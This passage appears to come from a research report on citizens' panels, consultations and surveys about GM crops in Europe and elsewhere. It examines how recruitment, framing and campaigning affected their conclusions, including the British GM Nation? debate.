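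In France the crops were already a political problem. Parliament's office for assessing science and technology organised the conference in six months, about half the time the Danish board considers necessary. It recruited participants through a marketing agency because one organiser feared that newspaper advertisements would attract people working secretly for pressure groups. The organisers wanted "average" citizens with no personal interest in the outcome.

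The panel was less docile than expected. Members interrupted the people teaching them and made the experts return to points they had skipped, and *Libération* ran a headline about citizens being discourteous to specialists. After questioning 27 experts, the panel worked through the night, taking 20 hours to write its report.

Many observers summed up the panel's conclusions as "yes, but". The panel didn't oppose GM crops in principle, but it wanted reliable labels, separate supply chains for GM and other food, new liability laws, and more public research into ecological risks. It also wanted representatives of society to take part in regulation. Its most specific demand was to stop using antibiotic-resistance marker genes, which scientists insert to identify the plant cells that have taken up the new DNA. Some members thought a moratorium was advisable until the conditions were met. Marris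 and Joly note that campaigners often quoted the call for a moratorium but left out the conditions.

Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, report that the Australian panel recommended caution but not a ban or a moratorium. Participedia describes the panel as diverse, and the Australia Museum (1999) published its report. A Monsanto representative treated the panelists as people who needed instruction and reassurance. They reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor and watched the report's presentation from the balcony.

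Canada, Denmark and Australia held conferences on food biotechnology in the same month, all using the same format. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) therefore had an unusual chance to compare them in *Publics at the technology table*.

According to Marris and Joly, panels at conferences before the French one tended to set conditions for developing a technology rather than vote for or against particular products, and much of what they recommended was about institutions. Even a partial call for a moratorium, as in France, was unusual.

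### Were the panels more cautious than their governments?

In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (2009), Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues compared panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. They found that the panels' recommendations were "almost always" more precautionary than the outlook common among governing elites. They use "precautionary" to mean wary of acting while serious harm remains possible, and "Promethean" to describe the elites' confidence that technology will bring progress and that people can manage its problems.

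The finding compares two groups, so it doesn't imply that the panels opposed GM food. A panel that accepts GM food only if it is labelled and somebody accepts liability is still more precautionary than a minister who accepts it without conditions.

Dryzek and colleagues think there are good structural reasons for the difference, and some are easy to imagine. French ministers in 1998 worried that the United States would bring a trade complaint against Europe. Panel members would be eating the food and didn't have to answer for trade or economic growth.

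Elites did not all think alike, however. In June 1996 Europe's environment ministers voted on whether to allow the sale of a GM maize. Thirteen countries voted against it, one abstained, and only France voted in favour. Two years later Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who ran the French conference, contradicted its panel on only two points in his own report. The panel wanted no antibiotic markers, while he wanted to ban one kind and judge the other case by case. He also wanted to keep any citizens' commission separate from the expert committee. Dryzek and colleagues allow for such variation, using Denmark as an example of a country whose elites were less Promethean because they had come to see environmental protection and economic growth as compatible.

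Where possible, they chose panels that had followed the same design. This makes countries easier to compare, but leaves open whether the design itself makes people cautious.

### Why the panels leaned towards caution

Organisers who use the Danish format ask a panel for recommendations, and a panel that simply approves of a technology has little to recommend. Several of the Danish panel's questions were about how to ensure things like independent research or a real choice for shoppers. These questions presuppose that GM food is coming, and the natural answer to them is a safeguard. Levidow (2022) argues that panels ended up discussing the criteria for regulating GM crops instead of choosing between directions for innovation.

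Panels using the Danish format distinguished between uses of a technology. Goodin and Dryzek describe a 1992 panel that deplored redesigning animals to suit harsh conditions on existing farms but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Britain's narrow-but-deep groups became more worried about risks even though they answered questionnaires instead of following the Danish procedure. The Danish format probably explains why the panels' reports look like lists of conditions, but not why the panels wanted those particular conditions.

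The pool of volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2019 the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) advertised for a similar panel on posters, radio and social media. According to BfR's *Revolution in the gene laboratory* (2020), 147 people applied, fewer than two for every million inhabitants. BfR then balanced its panel by age, sex and occupation, but this could not correct for whatever had made the applicants interested. *Participatory versus analytic approaches for understanding risk perceptions* (2023), a comparison of methods at three European agencies, warns that open calls often attract activists and wealthier or better-educated people. People who cannot spare the time tend to be missing.

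The French case counts somewhat against this explanation, since a marketing agency recruited people with no stake in the issue and they too asked for labels, liability rules and public research. But they still had to agree to give up three weekends. The 2003 survey of the British public is stronger evidence, because most people wanted independent regulation of GM food, evidently including people who would never have joined a panel. An organiser could measure the remaining bias by surveying everyone's views on GM food before inviting them, then comparing the answers of those who accepted with those who refused.

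Group discussion can also push people further in the direction they were already leaning, which psychologists call group polarisation. Writing a joint report may strengthen this effect. If one member wants a compensation fund and another wants more research, neither has much reason to object to the other's request, so both go into the report. A member who thinks the existing rules are strict enough has to argue, late at night, against each addition. The Danish rules increased the pressure to agree, because they allowed minority opinions only where members differed very widely.

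The French panel printed its disagreement about a moratorium, so the pressure to agree had limits. Outsiders may have influenced that passage more than this pressure did. Several scientists, Green politicians and campaigners at the conference urged the panel to recommend a moratorium, and Marris and Joly think this probably encouraged the panel.

Alarming news coverage is another possible explanation for the panels' caution. Most of the conferences took place between 1996 and 1999, when the controversy was growing, and Marris and Joly argue that governments turned to the format because their usual procedures had failed to settle it. But the Australian panel also recommended caution, and Goodin and Dryzek report that there had been hardly any public debate on GM food in Australia before it met.

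The remaining explanation is that the panels listened to the evidence and judged that caution was sensible. The Danish report supports this best. The panel dropped or softened some worries after hearing the experts, but was also unpersuaded by some of the promised benefits. It concluded that a switch to GM crops would probably not reduce pesticide use overall at that time. Panel members also noticed that the experts disagreed partly because of ideology, so it was reasonable not to rely entirely on any of them. *In search of “technological democracy”*, by Joly, Marris and Hermitte, describes French panel members thinking hard about what their own role should be towards the experts.

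Even careful judgement depends on what a panel happens to hear. The Danish panel said a good deal about patents, but the French panel made no recommendation about them. Patents became an issue in the French debate only in the summer of 1998, when the panel was finishing or had already ended, so the lack of a recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the French were less concerned.

The panels' reasons were good enough to explain their caution, but the format and recruitment could also have made them more cautious. None of the conferences included the comparisons needed to measure this effect.

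### What 15 people can and cannot show

A panel can show which considerations matter to people once they understand a technology, and under what conditions they would accept it. It can also find points of agreement among people who started with different views. For this purpose, Goodin and Dryzek ask only that a panel include the main social groups and starting opinions, not that it match their proportions in the population.

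A small panel can do this reasonably well. If a share p of the population holds some view, the chance that at least one member of a randomly chosen panel of n people holds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A panel of 15 has a 96 per cent chance of including someone who holds a view shared by 20 per cent of people. The chance falls to 79 per cent for a view that 10 per cent hold, and to 26 per cent for one that 2 per cent hold. A panel will therefore probably include the common views but may well miss those of a small minority, such as organic seed growers, who could have the most to lose.

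The same panel is almost useless for measuring how many people hold a view. Suppose 40 per cent of a country wants a ban on GM crops. A random panel of 15 would still have a majority for a ban about one time in five. Two such panels would have opposite majorities about one time in three, even if the organisers made no mistakes and nobody changed their mind.

Sponsors can use a deliberative poll to get percentages from people who have had time to learn about the subject. A random sample of 250 to 500 people answer a survey, hear experts, discuss the subject in small groups, and answer the survey again. The margin of error is about four to six percentage points. The organisers claim that the results represent what the public would think if it knew more, which assumes that the people who agree to come are like those who refuse.

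An ordinary survey can include many more people than a small panel, but it works poorly when they have never thought about the subject. When the European Food Safety Authority surveyed 8,600 people about new genetic techniques in 2021, only 36 per cent had heard of them. Asked whether all of these techniques involve inserting a foreign gene, 15 per cent answered correctly, 38 per cent incorrectly, and 47 per cent did not know. Many opinions about whether to allow the techniques would presumably have been about something other than the techniques themselves.

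### Has anybody repeated a panel?

The obvious test of a panel's conclusions is to recruit two or more panels in the same way, ask them the same question and keep them apart. None of the comparisons of GM conferences describes such a test. The French organisers would not set up an official evaluation of their single panel, although several groups of researchers proposed one.

The three conferences of March 1999 are the most alike in time and subject, but they took place in different countries with different experts, so any difference in their conclusions could be due to the country, the experts or chance.

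In New Zealand, a panel from 1996 met again on 8 May 1999. *Lay Forum on Genetically Engineered Foods* (ecoglobe, 1999) reports that 14 people questioned seven speakers in the morning and wrote their conclusions in the afternoon. The newsletter, which opposed GM food, called the result a vote of no confidence in the country's safeguards. Two days later, the editor explained in *Draft conclusions of the Lay Panel of 8 May 1999* (ecoglobe, 1999) that the panel had complained of having only "90 seconds" to write. The panel had therefore copied most of its conclusions from 1996, and the editor found their tone too positive to fit the earlier headline. The similarity between the 1996 and 1999 conclusions is evidence of a shortage of time rather than of a stable opinion.

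According to Participedia, the 16 members of Denmark's 2005 citizens' jury on new GM plants met from 28 April to 2 May and favoured growing such plants under strict control. The Danish panel of 1999 had also preferred strict control to a ban, but it met six years earlier, used a different format and considered older GM plants. The two results mildly support the view that Danish panels tend to prefer strict control to a ban.

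BfR's 2019 conference tests whether the pattern extends to gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place and does not have to add a gene from another species. The institute picked ten men and ten women from 147 applicants and gave each 500 euros. They met over three weekends and chose 14 experts from a list of 32. An outside agency moderated the discussions, and the institute did not help write the conclusions.

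The panel's 15 pages cover plants, animals and people. Like the GM reports, they contain demands and proposals for legislation. The members also warned that new technology must not distract society from becoming more sustainable. But they said at the outset that their views differed. Where they disagreed, they suggested assessing the final product rather than the technology used to make it. The Danish panel 20 years earlier had wanted shoppers to know about the technology even when it left no trace in the product.

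The German panel also set conditions. It is weaker evidence that lay people are more cautious than elites, because supporters of gene editing had also been asking regulators to judge the product. The comparison is inexact too, because the panel had to consider medical uses, which many people who dislike GM food accept.

BfR also surveyed the members before and after the conference to see whether taking part had changed their attitudes, but a survey of 20 people could detect only a large change.

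## How far did the framing of the question shape the answers?

When European regulators decided whether a GM crop could go on sale, they asked mainly whether it was safe. Members of the public asked about safety too, but when they could raise their own questions, they also asked who would benefit, who would be liable for any damage, whether anybody needed the crop, and whether they could trust the regulators. A consultation only about safety could record people's answers accurately and still miss much of what they wanted to say.

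Social scientists call this a problem of framing. Framing is the choice of question, background material and permitted answers, which together determine what a discussion can be about.

### What people asked when researchers left the subject open

The best evidence of what people wanted to discuss comes from the PABE study, which the European Commission funded. Its report, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), describes 55 discussion groups, with 432 people in all, that met between September 1998 and the autumn of 1999. The groups were in Britain, France, Italy, Germany (only Baden-Württemberg) and Spain (only Catalonia).

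Each team recruited 11 groups and made them as different from one another as it could. They included groups of churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children, country dwellers and people with a scientific education. The teams left out farmers and anyone else whose work was closely related to the controversy.

Except in Germany, recruiters did not mention GM. They told people the discussion would be about changes in food. In the groups that met in early 1999, the facilitator spent half an hour on food and farming in general before introducing the term and asking what it brought to mind. The group got a short definition and some examples only after answering. In the last half-hour, people responded to typical arguments from a regulator, a biotechnology company and an environmental organisation.

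Marris and colleagues condensed what they heard into 12 questions, which fall into six subjects:

| Subject | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Need | Why do we need GM crops, and who will benefit? |
| Decisions | Who decided to develop them, and how? |
| Choice | Why did nobody tell us they were in our food, and why can't we effectively avoid them? |
| Regulators | Are they strong enough to stand up to large companies, and can they enforce their own rules? |
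| Risk | Has anybody seriously assessed the risks? What about long-term effects, and things that nobody can know yet? |
| Liability | What is the plan if something unexpected goes wrong, and who will be responsible? |

A safety assessment can address only the questions about risk, and not all of those.

Participants knew little about genetic engineering and readily admitted it. Those with a scientific education generally understood the techniques no better. But few of the groups' concerns depended on mistaken beliefs about genes. People argued mostly from what they had seen of institutions, such as rules that nobody enforced and assurances that turned out to be wrong. They regarded BSE as typical of how officials handle risk. They did not demand zero risk. They took it for granted that science could not foresee everything, and objected to officials denying this.

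Some of the questions people asked were scientific, such as whether a maize that killed one insect would harm others, how soon the pest would become resistant, and whether weedkiller would remain in the soya they ate. According to Marris and colleagues, experts had left some of these matters out of their early risk assessments and took them up only after the controversy began. The public's concerns were therefore about gaps in the science as well as about values.

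The researchers had expected the countries to differ, because the debate over GM crops was fierce in Britain and France but fairly quiet in Spain. They found much the same arguments in all five countries. The concerns may really have been common to all of them, but the five teams also shared a discussion guide and a list of themes to look for, which included people's experience of untrustworthy behaviour in affairs such as BSE. Researchers looking for distrust are more likely to find it. The researchers considered and rejected this explanation, but accepted that only a comparison with other researchers' findings could settle the question.

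*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) provides such a comparison. The researchers ran at least four discussion groups in each of ten European countries and also found more similarities than differences. People asked why anyone should alter food that was already good and plentiful. They wondered whether regulators could keep up and whether to trust government and industry. This supports the PABE findings well, although these researchers also used a common guide and followed up questions of trust and regulation when they arose.

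Gaskell and colleagues looked at a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. 62 per cent of respondents saw risks in GM food and no benefits, 18 per cent saw both, 14 per cent saw only benefits, and 6 per cent saw neither. They conclude that the lack of visible benefit may explain opposition to GM food better than fear of the risks.

Their figures suggest that perceived benefits and perceived risks both mattered. Among people who saw both, 52 per cent wanted GM food encouraged, compared with at most 17 per cent of those who saw only risks, a difference of at least 35 points. Support was 81 per cent among those who saw only benefits, 29 points higher than among those who saw both. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who already dislike a technology may deny its benefits for that reason. Even so, a survey that asked only about risks would have missed the larger of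 these two differences.

PABE had its own framing, because the researchers deliberately gave participants little information. Participants became more hostile to GM crops as a session went on, and Marris and colleagues attribute this to the lack of satisfactory answers to their questions. The Danish panel of 1999 could question experts, and it dropped or softened some of its worries afterwards. Some of the hostility in the PABE groups may have arisen because people spent two hours thinking of good questions that nobody in the room could answer.

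### Three ways of narrowing a discussion

An organiser can narrow a discussion by choosing the question, the background material or the form of the answer. Each of these choices narrowed the discussion in at least one exercise on GM crops.

In a German assessment of GM crops, environmental groups and the organisers disagreed about which question to ask. The Berlin Science Centre, a research institute, began the assessment in 1991 with money from a ministry that was promoting biotechnology. It dealt with crops that tolerate weedkiller. The 50 or so participants came from industry, regulatory authorities, farming associations, and consumer and environmental groups rather than from the general public. The organisers asked them what the consequences of these crops would be. Environmental groups wanted to start from the farmer's problem, weeds, and compare GM crops with other ways of controlling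 them, but the organisers refused.

Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, explains that the assessment took existing intensive farming as its standard of comparison, so a GM crop looked acceptable if it was no worse than a conventional crop and its weedkillers. Critics had to produce evidence of a relevant risk to justify a ban, but supporters did not have to show a benefit. The environmental groups walked out before the end, complaining among other things about the time it took to comment on long expert reports.

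The Steering Board of GM Nation? asked its contractors for "objective" background information. The material they eventually produced included opposing views, but the workbook for the narrow-but-deep groups did not say whose views they were. Leaving out the sources had some merit, since readers who don't know that a claim comes from Monsanto or Greenpeace have to consider the claim itself. But the PABE participants judged GM crops largely by the record of the institutions behind them, and readers can't do that if they don't know who is making an argument. The official evaluators doubted how meaningful information was without its source. The harm was probably limited, because members of these groups also had two weeks to look for information elsewhere.

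The British consensus conference of 1994 shows that the form of the answer can matter. Its organisers told the panel to write a single report with no minority views. Panel members had talked among themselves about who controlled the technology, including who set research priorities. In the report, according to Levidow, this became largely a matter of safety controls and patents. Removing the disagreements made it easy for both sides to claim the report. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support", while a campaigning group published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel differed from the government.

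### How GM Nation? tried to let the public choose the issues

The organisers of GM Nation? knew that the framing of a question could shape the answers, so they began with preparatory workshops. *Consulting citizens* (Lezaun and Soneryd, 2007) describes the workshops' method, which the consultants took partly from psychotherapy. The facilitators followed whatever subjects participants raised and decided what to ask next by how energetically people spoke about them.

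This worked to some extent. The questionnaire that came out of the workshops asked about profit and the public interest as well as health and the environment. At the open meetings, people could talk about almost anything. Some compared what ministers said about GM crops with what they had said about Iraqi weapons before the invasion a few months earlier. The chair at first tried to bring them back to the subject because the debate was not about the war. He was right as far as the safety of eating GM maize was concerned, but the government's recent record on another subject is relevant evidence when people are deciding whether to believe its assurances.

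The government, however, had divided the subject before the debate began by setting up separate science and economic reviews. It had a good reason, since public debate cannot establish facts such as how far pollen travels. But the PABE questions do not fit neatly into separate reviews. To judge whether a GM crop is needed, people have to know how it would affect farmers' costs and wildlife, as well as what sort of farming they want.

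The timetable made this worse. Some of the two reviews' results came out after the debate had ended, so people at the meetings could not question them or use them in their arguments. The reviewers also could not take full account of what the public said.

The government itself combined the three parts in a single reply in March 2004. Lezaun and Soneryd point out that this let ministers answer the public's concerns with material from the other two reviews. The ministers concluded that the existing rules could deal with most of those concerns. That is a reasonable answer to someone who worries about allergies, but a poor one to someone who doubts that regulators will enforce the rules, which was one of the most common doubts in the PABE groups.

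### Did sponsors separate expert matters from lay ones?

Levidow thinks this division was part of a pattern. He examined exercises in Denmark, Germany, Britain and France and argues that their sponsors left matters such as risk for experts to decide, while citizens could express views on matters such as ethics. Objections to the technology as a whole, or to the companies that controlled it, then became requests for better regulation. For example, a question about who should control the food supply might become a request for food labels. Levidow says the exercises "biotechnologised democracy", because the discussions took the technology for granted and dealt with how to manage it.

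He saw one example in February 2003, at a Royal Society meeting on GM crops held as part of the government's science review. The chair let speakers say that the world needed GM crops to feed people or protect the environment, but cut off anyone who questioned this, for going beyond science. Both sides were addressing the same question, so the chair should have allowed both or ruled both beyond science.

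Apart from that meeting and the last part of the 1994 conference, Levidow relies on documents and other researchers' accounts. He chose well-known cases and preferred critical accounts because they brought out conflicts that neutral ones might miss. This approach is a sensible way to study how a boundary between experts and citizens can arise, but it can't show how common such boundaries were.

The German exercise fits Levidow's argument well, but some of his other cases fit it only loosely. The French panel discussed whether multinational companies threatened farmers' independence, and most of the 1999 Danish panel's questions were about matters other than food safety. The British science review was also more open than its Royal Society meeting suggests. Its organisers consulted environmental groups about whom to appoint to its panel, and the panel's report drew attention to gaps in knowledge.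 Levidow can reply that the French and Danish panels still mostly recommended new rules, but they may have done so because their members wanted rules, not because an organiser had talked them out of something more radical.

### Did the consultation create the opinions it reported?

Lezaun and Soneryd go further, arguing that the organisers of focus groups, citizens' juries and similar methods help to produce the opinions they later report. Organisers do this by deciding who counts as the public and how those people should behave. Lezaun and Soneryd call these methods "technologies of elicitation" and compare the specialists who run them to an extractive industry.

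The narrow-but-deep groups are the main example from Britain. Recruiters turned away people who had recently worked in biotechnology, journalism, public relations or a campaigning organisation, and accepted farmers only if they said they had a completely open mind about GM crops. The official report then presented the groups as people with no fixed position. It also argued that GM was not an important issue in most people's lives, so anyone who wrote a letter about it must be unusual.

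Lezaun and Soneryd compare the ideal participant to the *idiotes* of ancient Greece, a private person who took no part in public affairs. The consultants valued such people because they could change their minds, and recorded with satisfaction how their views changed. The government then treated these changing views as a fixed list of concerns that it could answer one by one. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes a similar criticism of citizens' assemblies, describing them as a technocratic way of managing populations.

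Lezaun and Soneryd used only public documents to study GM Nation?, and they do not accuse anyone of a hidden agenda. Their argument about the screening is convincing. If recruiters remove everyone with a firm opinion, the remaining people will look more undecided than the country is.

The claim that the methods created the opinions is less convincing. The results of the MORI survey, which did not screen out committed people, were close to those of the narrow-but-deep groups on possible benefits and to those of the questionnaires on long-term health effects. This much agreement would be surprising if each method had produced its own opinions. However, the survey took its statements from the debate, so it cannot show what people would have said without prompting. The methods probably did more to change which subjects came up and how many people appeared to hold each view than to create the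 views themselves.

### Can anybody use the answers to an open question?

Organisers can reply that somebody has to choose the subject of any discussion. Marris and colleagues accept that, in their own work too, the questions researchers ask inevitably affect the answers. Their groups talked about GM crops because a facilitator raised the subject, and if the groups had had another two hours, they might have preferred to discuss food prices.

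There is also the practical objection that officials can act only within their powers. If the law lets a regulator refuse a crop only on safety grounds, the regulator cannot act on a finding that nobody needs the crop, however carefully people reached it.

Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the German assessment, defended limiting it to claims that evidence could settle. He argued that this put participants under pressure either to agree or to justify their dissent. He thought the environmental groups were using risk as a substitute for political objections, and that they should have argued openly about democracy and who decides how society develops. But his procedure gave them no place to do so, which weakens his defence. Bernhard Gill, a social scientist who attended, told Levidow that some participants had understood the exercise as a kind of parliament, whereas van den Daele later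 described it as a court of science.

A Swedish consultation on the risks of mobile phones shows that an open agenda can lead to disputes and delay. In 2004 and 2005 the country's radiation authority brought together phone companies, officials and campaigners, let them help decide what to discuss, and promised them a part in writing the report. The campaigners compared the draft with tape recordings and concluded that some of the wording had shifted in the authority's favour. By April 2007 there was still no report.

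An open agenda can still lead to specific proposals. The Danish panel of 1999 chose its own questions and made proposals that a minister could accept or reject, such as a levy on producers. Its members were ordinary citizens with no position to defend, and they had a deadline, while the Swedish organisers were asking committed opponents to agree on a text. That probably explains the different results better than how open the question was.

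### Experiments on wording

The studies of Danish, German and British exercises are interpretations of single cases. A researcher can show that an organiser excluded a question, but has to guess what the participants would have concluded if it had been allowed. Survey researchers can test the effect of a question more directly by giving different versions of it to similar people.

In *Impact of Abstract Versus Concrete Conceptualization of Genetic Modification (GM) Technology*, Tallapragada, Hardy and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,470 American adults to read different descriptions of GM. People who read concrete language were more supportive of GM, both in general and for particular uses, and more willing to buy GM products than people who read abstract language. Because the assignment was random, the wording must have caused the difference.

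*The Impact of Product Attribute Wording on Consumer Acceptance of Biotechnology Applications* compares two nearly identical versions of a conjoint questionnaire, in which people judge products that differ in several features and researchers work out how much each feature counts. Consumers in the American Midwest valued one feature negatively in the version that called it "GM" and positively in the version that called it "reduced environmental impact". The two labels gave people different information, since the first names a method that many people dislike and the second names a benefit but not how the producer achieved it. The result therefore shows the effect of telling people different facts as much as the effect of wording.

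Choi's *Americans unsure about GM foods* reports a similar effect in a Rutgers University survey, where simply mentioning possible benefits often raised approval considerably. The Food Policy Institute's *Public Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) suggests why answers moved so easily. Only half of Americans knew that GM foods were on sale, and little more than a third had ever discussed biotechnology. People who have hardly thought about a subject are likely to base their answers on whatever information the question contains.

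Earlier questions in a survey can also shape later answers. In *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, McFadden and Lusk (2016) found that people overestimated how much they knew about GM food, and that factual questions made them reconsider how much they knew. McFadden and Lusk doubt that opinion polls are a good basis for GM food policy.

Supporters of genetic engineering complain about framing too, not only its critics. Every year, people in Switzerland say in an official survey how dangerous they think genetic engineering is in food production, and defenders of the country's moratorium have cited the answers as proof that consumers reject it. Sciena's *We are less sceptical of genetic engineering than assumed* objects that a single question about danger cannot show this. Levidow thinks talking only about risk makes opposition look narrower than it is, while the Swiss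 article says it makes opposition look larger. Both could be right, since a person who calls GM food dangerous might still buy it for a good enough reason, and a person who calls it safe might not want it.

These experiments are strong evidence that wording changes the quick answers of people who know little about GM, most of them American, but weaker evidence about panels. Panel members have days to notice what a question leaves out and can press the experts about it, as the French panel did. But the question also helps determine which witnesses a panel hears and what it reads, so a narrow question could influence a three-day panel more than a three-minute survey. Survey experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

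## Did campaigners or sponsors capture the debates?

The biotechnology industry said that campaigners had taken over the GM Nation? debate. Critics said that sponsors had controlled other exercises from the start. Both alleged capture, meaning control of a process or its result by an organised interest. Most of the accusers had a stake in the argument over GM crops, so their accusations alone are not enough to establish capture.

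### What would show capture

A campaign can fill a hall or send in hundreds of forms. A sponsor doesn't need to, because it can choose the question and the witnesses. Each possible sign of capture also has an innocent explanation:

| Possible sign | What an investigator could look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated attendance | One group's members take most of the seats at many meetings | They heard about the meetings from the group and wanted to go |
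| Template responses | Many replies contain the same unusual sentences | People who agree with each other tick the same boxes |
| Control of the agenda or evidence | One interest picks the witnesses or rewrites the report | Somebody has to choose, and may choose fairly |
| A result that depends on the group | The conclusion changes when its members' replies are left out | Its members really do hold a view that is rarer elsewhere |

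An organisation does not capture a public debate by telling its members about it and urging them to attend. The Danish state even paid for this kind of mobilisation. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (Levidow, 2009) describes how parliament set aside money in the 1980s for environmental groups and trade unions to stimulate argument about biotechnology. One of the groups, NOAH, held ten public conferences.

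Mobilisation becomes capture when a group hides its part in the replies, keeps other people from being heard, or gains control of the conclusions. A sponsor that invites everyone to reply and then presents the replies as the country's opinion is responsible for that mistake.

### The charge against anti-GM groups

Less than two weeks after the debate closed, *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, wrote in an editorial that anti-GM lobbyists had used "campaigning tactics" at open meetings and that other members of the public had complained. The campaigners at GMWatch reprinted the editorial in *The corporate conquest of Nature* and replied that Campbell gave no evidence. They added that supporters of GM crops, such as the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute, had organised meetings too. That November, Radford (2003) reported in *Scientists complain GM debate was mishandled* that more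 than 100 scientists had written to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to say that anti-GM groups had hijacked meetings.

The chairman of a Commons committee told Malcolm Grant, who had chaired the Steering Board, that the main criticism of the debate was that it "was always going to be hijacked" by campaigners on one side or the other. Lezaun and Soneryd quote this remark, along with a board member's complaint after the first meeting that people were using it "as a platform to publicise their views". That complaint seems weak, because people are expected to express their views at a public debate.

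The Agricultural Biotechnology Council made the most specific accusation, saying that cluster analysis clearly identified nearly 80 per cent of the response forms as the work of campaigning groups. Grant rejected this. According to *The origins of the debate*, the opening chapter of the evaluators' book, the largest companies had formed the council to counter environmentalists' claims about GM. GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* (2003), which reprints The Independent's coverage, notes that the council's chairman, Paul Rylott, had sat on the Steering Board and had not dissented from its report. Clare Devereux of the Five Year Freeze, an anti-GM campaign, was also a member (Open University, *GM*), so neither side controlled the agenda alone.

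Members of the evaluation team watched all six national meetings, which participants generally thought were fair, and Rowe and colleagues do not list a takeover by campaigners among the debate's main problems. This is good evidence about the national meetings but weak evidence about the hundreds of local ones, where a small group could more easily have dominated and usually no evaluator was present.

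*New Scientist* also wrote that opponents had hijacked meetings. It reported a count of five opponents for every supporter or neutral person, and said the National Federation of Women's Institutes had urged its members to attend. The federation's chairman, Barbara Gill, replied that its website had encouraged members to take part whatever their views, and that six weeks was too short for most of them to find a meeting, let alone organise one. She asked why anyone should accuse a membership organisation of hijacking a public debate by encouraging its members to join in.

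GMWatch's *WI response to claims they fixed the public debate* (2003), which reprints Gill's letter, says that the five-to-one count came from industry lobbyists and was not in the board's report. Gill accepted the count and suggested it might simply reflect public opinion. It did not, since supporters and neutral people together outnumbered opponents in that summer's MORI survey. But she was right in her main point that WI members, who had voted in 1999 for a moratorium of at least five years on commercial growing, were as entitled to attend as anyone else.

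### What the response forms can and cannot prove

Cluster analysis groups questionnaires with similar answers, but it doesn't show why the answers are similar. The debate's form had thirteen statements to tick. Suppose that opponents of GM crops each fill it in alone, with a 95 per cent chance of giving the typical opponent's answer to each statement, independently of their other answers. The chance that all thirteen answers are typical is 0.95¹³, or 51 per cent, and the chance that at least twelve are is 86 per cent. An analyst would therefore find a large cluster of nearly identical forms even though nobody had coordinated the answers.

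Better evidence would have been the same odd phrases in people's written answers, or bundles of forms arriving together from one address.

The results set an upper limit on how much a campaign could have contributed. Out of every 100 forms, 86 came from people who were unhappy about eating GM food and 8 from people who were happy. In the MORI survey there were 1.6 unhappy people for each happy one. If the happy people who sent forms all did so unprompted, and unhappy people were just as likely to reply unprompted, then unhappy people would have sent about 13 forms without a campaign. That leaves 73 that a campaign could account for. This is less than the council's figure, even though the calculation assumes that unhappy people were no more inclined than happy people to reply on their own.

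If unhappy people were three times as likely as happy people to reply without prompting, the campaign's share would fall to about 48% of forms. If they were nearly seven times as likely, the totals could be explained without any campaign. The totals fit any of these possibilities, so they can't show how many forms campaigners prompted. The council's claim could be true only if the remaining respondents were friendlier to GM food than the country as a whole.

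The last test in the table, leaving out the organised group, can also be done roughly. People who had been to meetings answered the forms much as others did, so packed halls did not produce the questionnaire results. A campaign by post or online could still have done so. The survey and the 77 recruited participants give a broader test because neither depended on who chose to turn up. Distrust of the government was just as evident in the survey, and the 77 also opposed early commercial growing. But the near-unanimous denial of any benefits and the majority for a permanent ban both disappeared.

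This test removes everyone who was unusually keen, whether or not a group had prompted them, so it cannot distinguish people mobilised by campaigners from those who took part on their own initiative. Campaigners surely encouraged some people to take part and probably made the majorities larger, but there is no good evidence that they controlled the debate or invented its main finding. UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), a briefing for members, noted that other exercises had also found deep public reservations about GM.

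The Commons committee agreed that the debate had failed to reach much beyond people who already held views. But it blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline", according to *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a summary of the committee's report by its publisher, TSO. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, went further and said the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". He was a critic of GM crops who had left the government, so his account of its motives needs some caution. Grant confirmed only that he had to fight for more money and time. He got twice the original budget and a longer timetable, which officials would have been unlikely to grant if they wanted to stifle the debate.

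### Why critics walked out in Germany and the Netherlands

Sponsors have more ways than campaigners to control a debate, but people who suspect sponsors of doing so can refuse to take part. In the German assessment of weedkiller-tolerant crops, which ran from 1991 to 1993, the environmental groups and the research institutes working with them withdrew before the conclusions were ready. They had already lost the argument over whether to compare GM crops with other ways of controlling weeds. They also had to comment on long expert reports without pay, and one of their experts later said he had never realized that paperwork could stop people from taking part.

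Levidow calls the groups' position a "participation trap". They would lend their names to an assessment that took the technology for granted if they stayed, but officials could treat them as having no scientific case if they left. Leaving also freed staff for public protest and preserved the groups' credibility with their own members. The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that anyone who claims scientific support in public must accept scientific judgement on questions of fact.

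The organisers finished without them. Supporters of the crops argued that the risks resembled those of conventional crops and weedkillers. Participants thought many of the problems needed no political action beyond the existing approval procedures. Levidow thinks this reinforced the government's policy, which did not begin to change until 2002.

The ministry that paid for the assessment was promoting biotechnology, and the organisers controlled the question, so the charge of capture has some force if capture is judged by who controlled the agenda. But the organisers had invited declared opponents and heard their evidence, and nobody has shown that the ministry dictated the findings. The organisers' clearest fault was failing to explain beforehand how little the assessment could decide.

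Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where a government-appointed committee under Jan Terlouw, a former minister, ran a national debate called Food and Genes in 2001. A group of environmental and development organisations, including Greenpeace, withdrew partway through. They complained that the information favoured GM food, and that the debate focused on the conditions for accepting it, with too little room to ask whether anybody needed it. The committee carried on and reported in January 2002.

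When critics walk out of a debate, they damage its result, because the remaining participants hear a weaker case against the technology and nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions if the critics had stayed. A walkout cannot prove that the sponsor had captured the debate, however, because a group that expects to lose also has a reason to leave.

### The Food Standards Agency's GM dialogue

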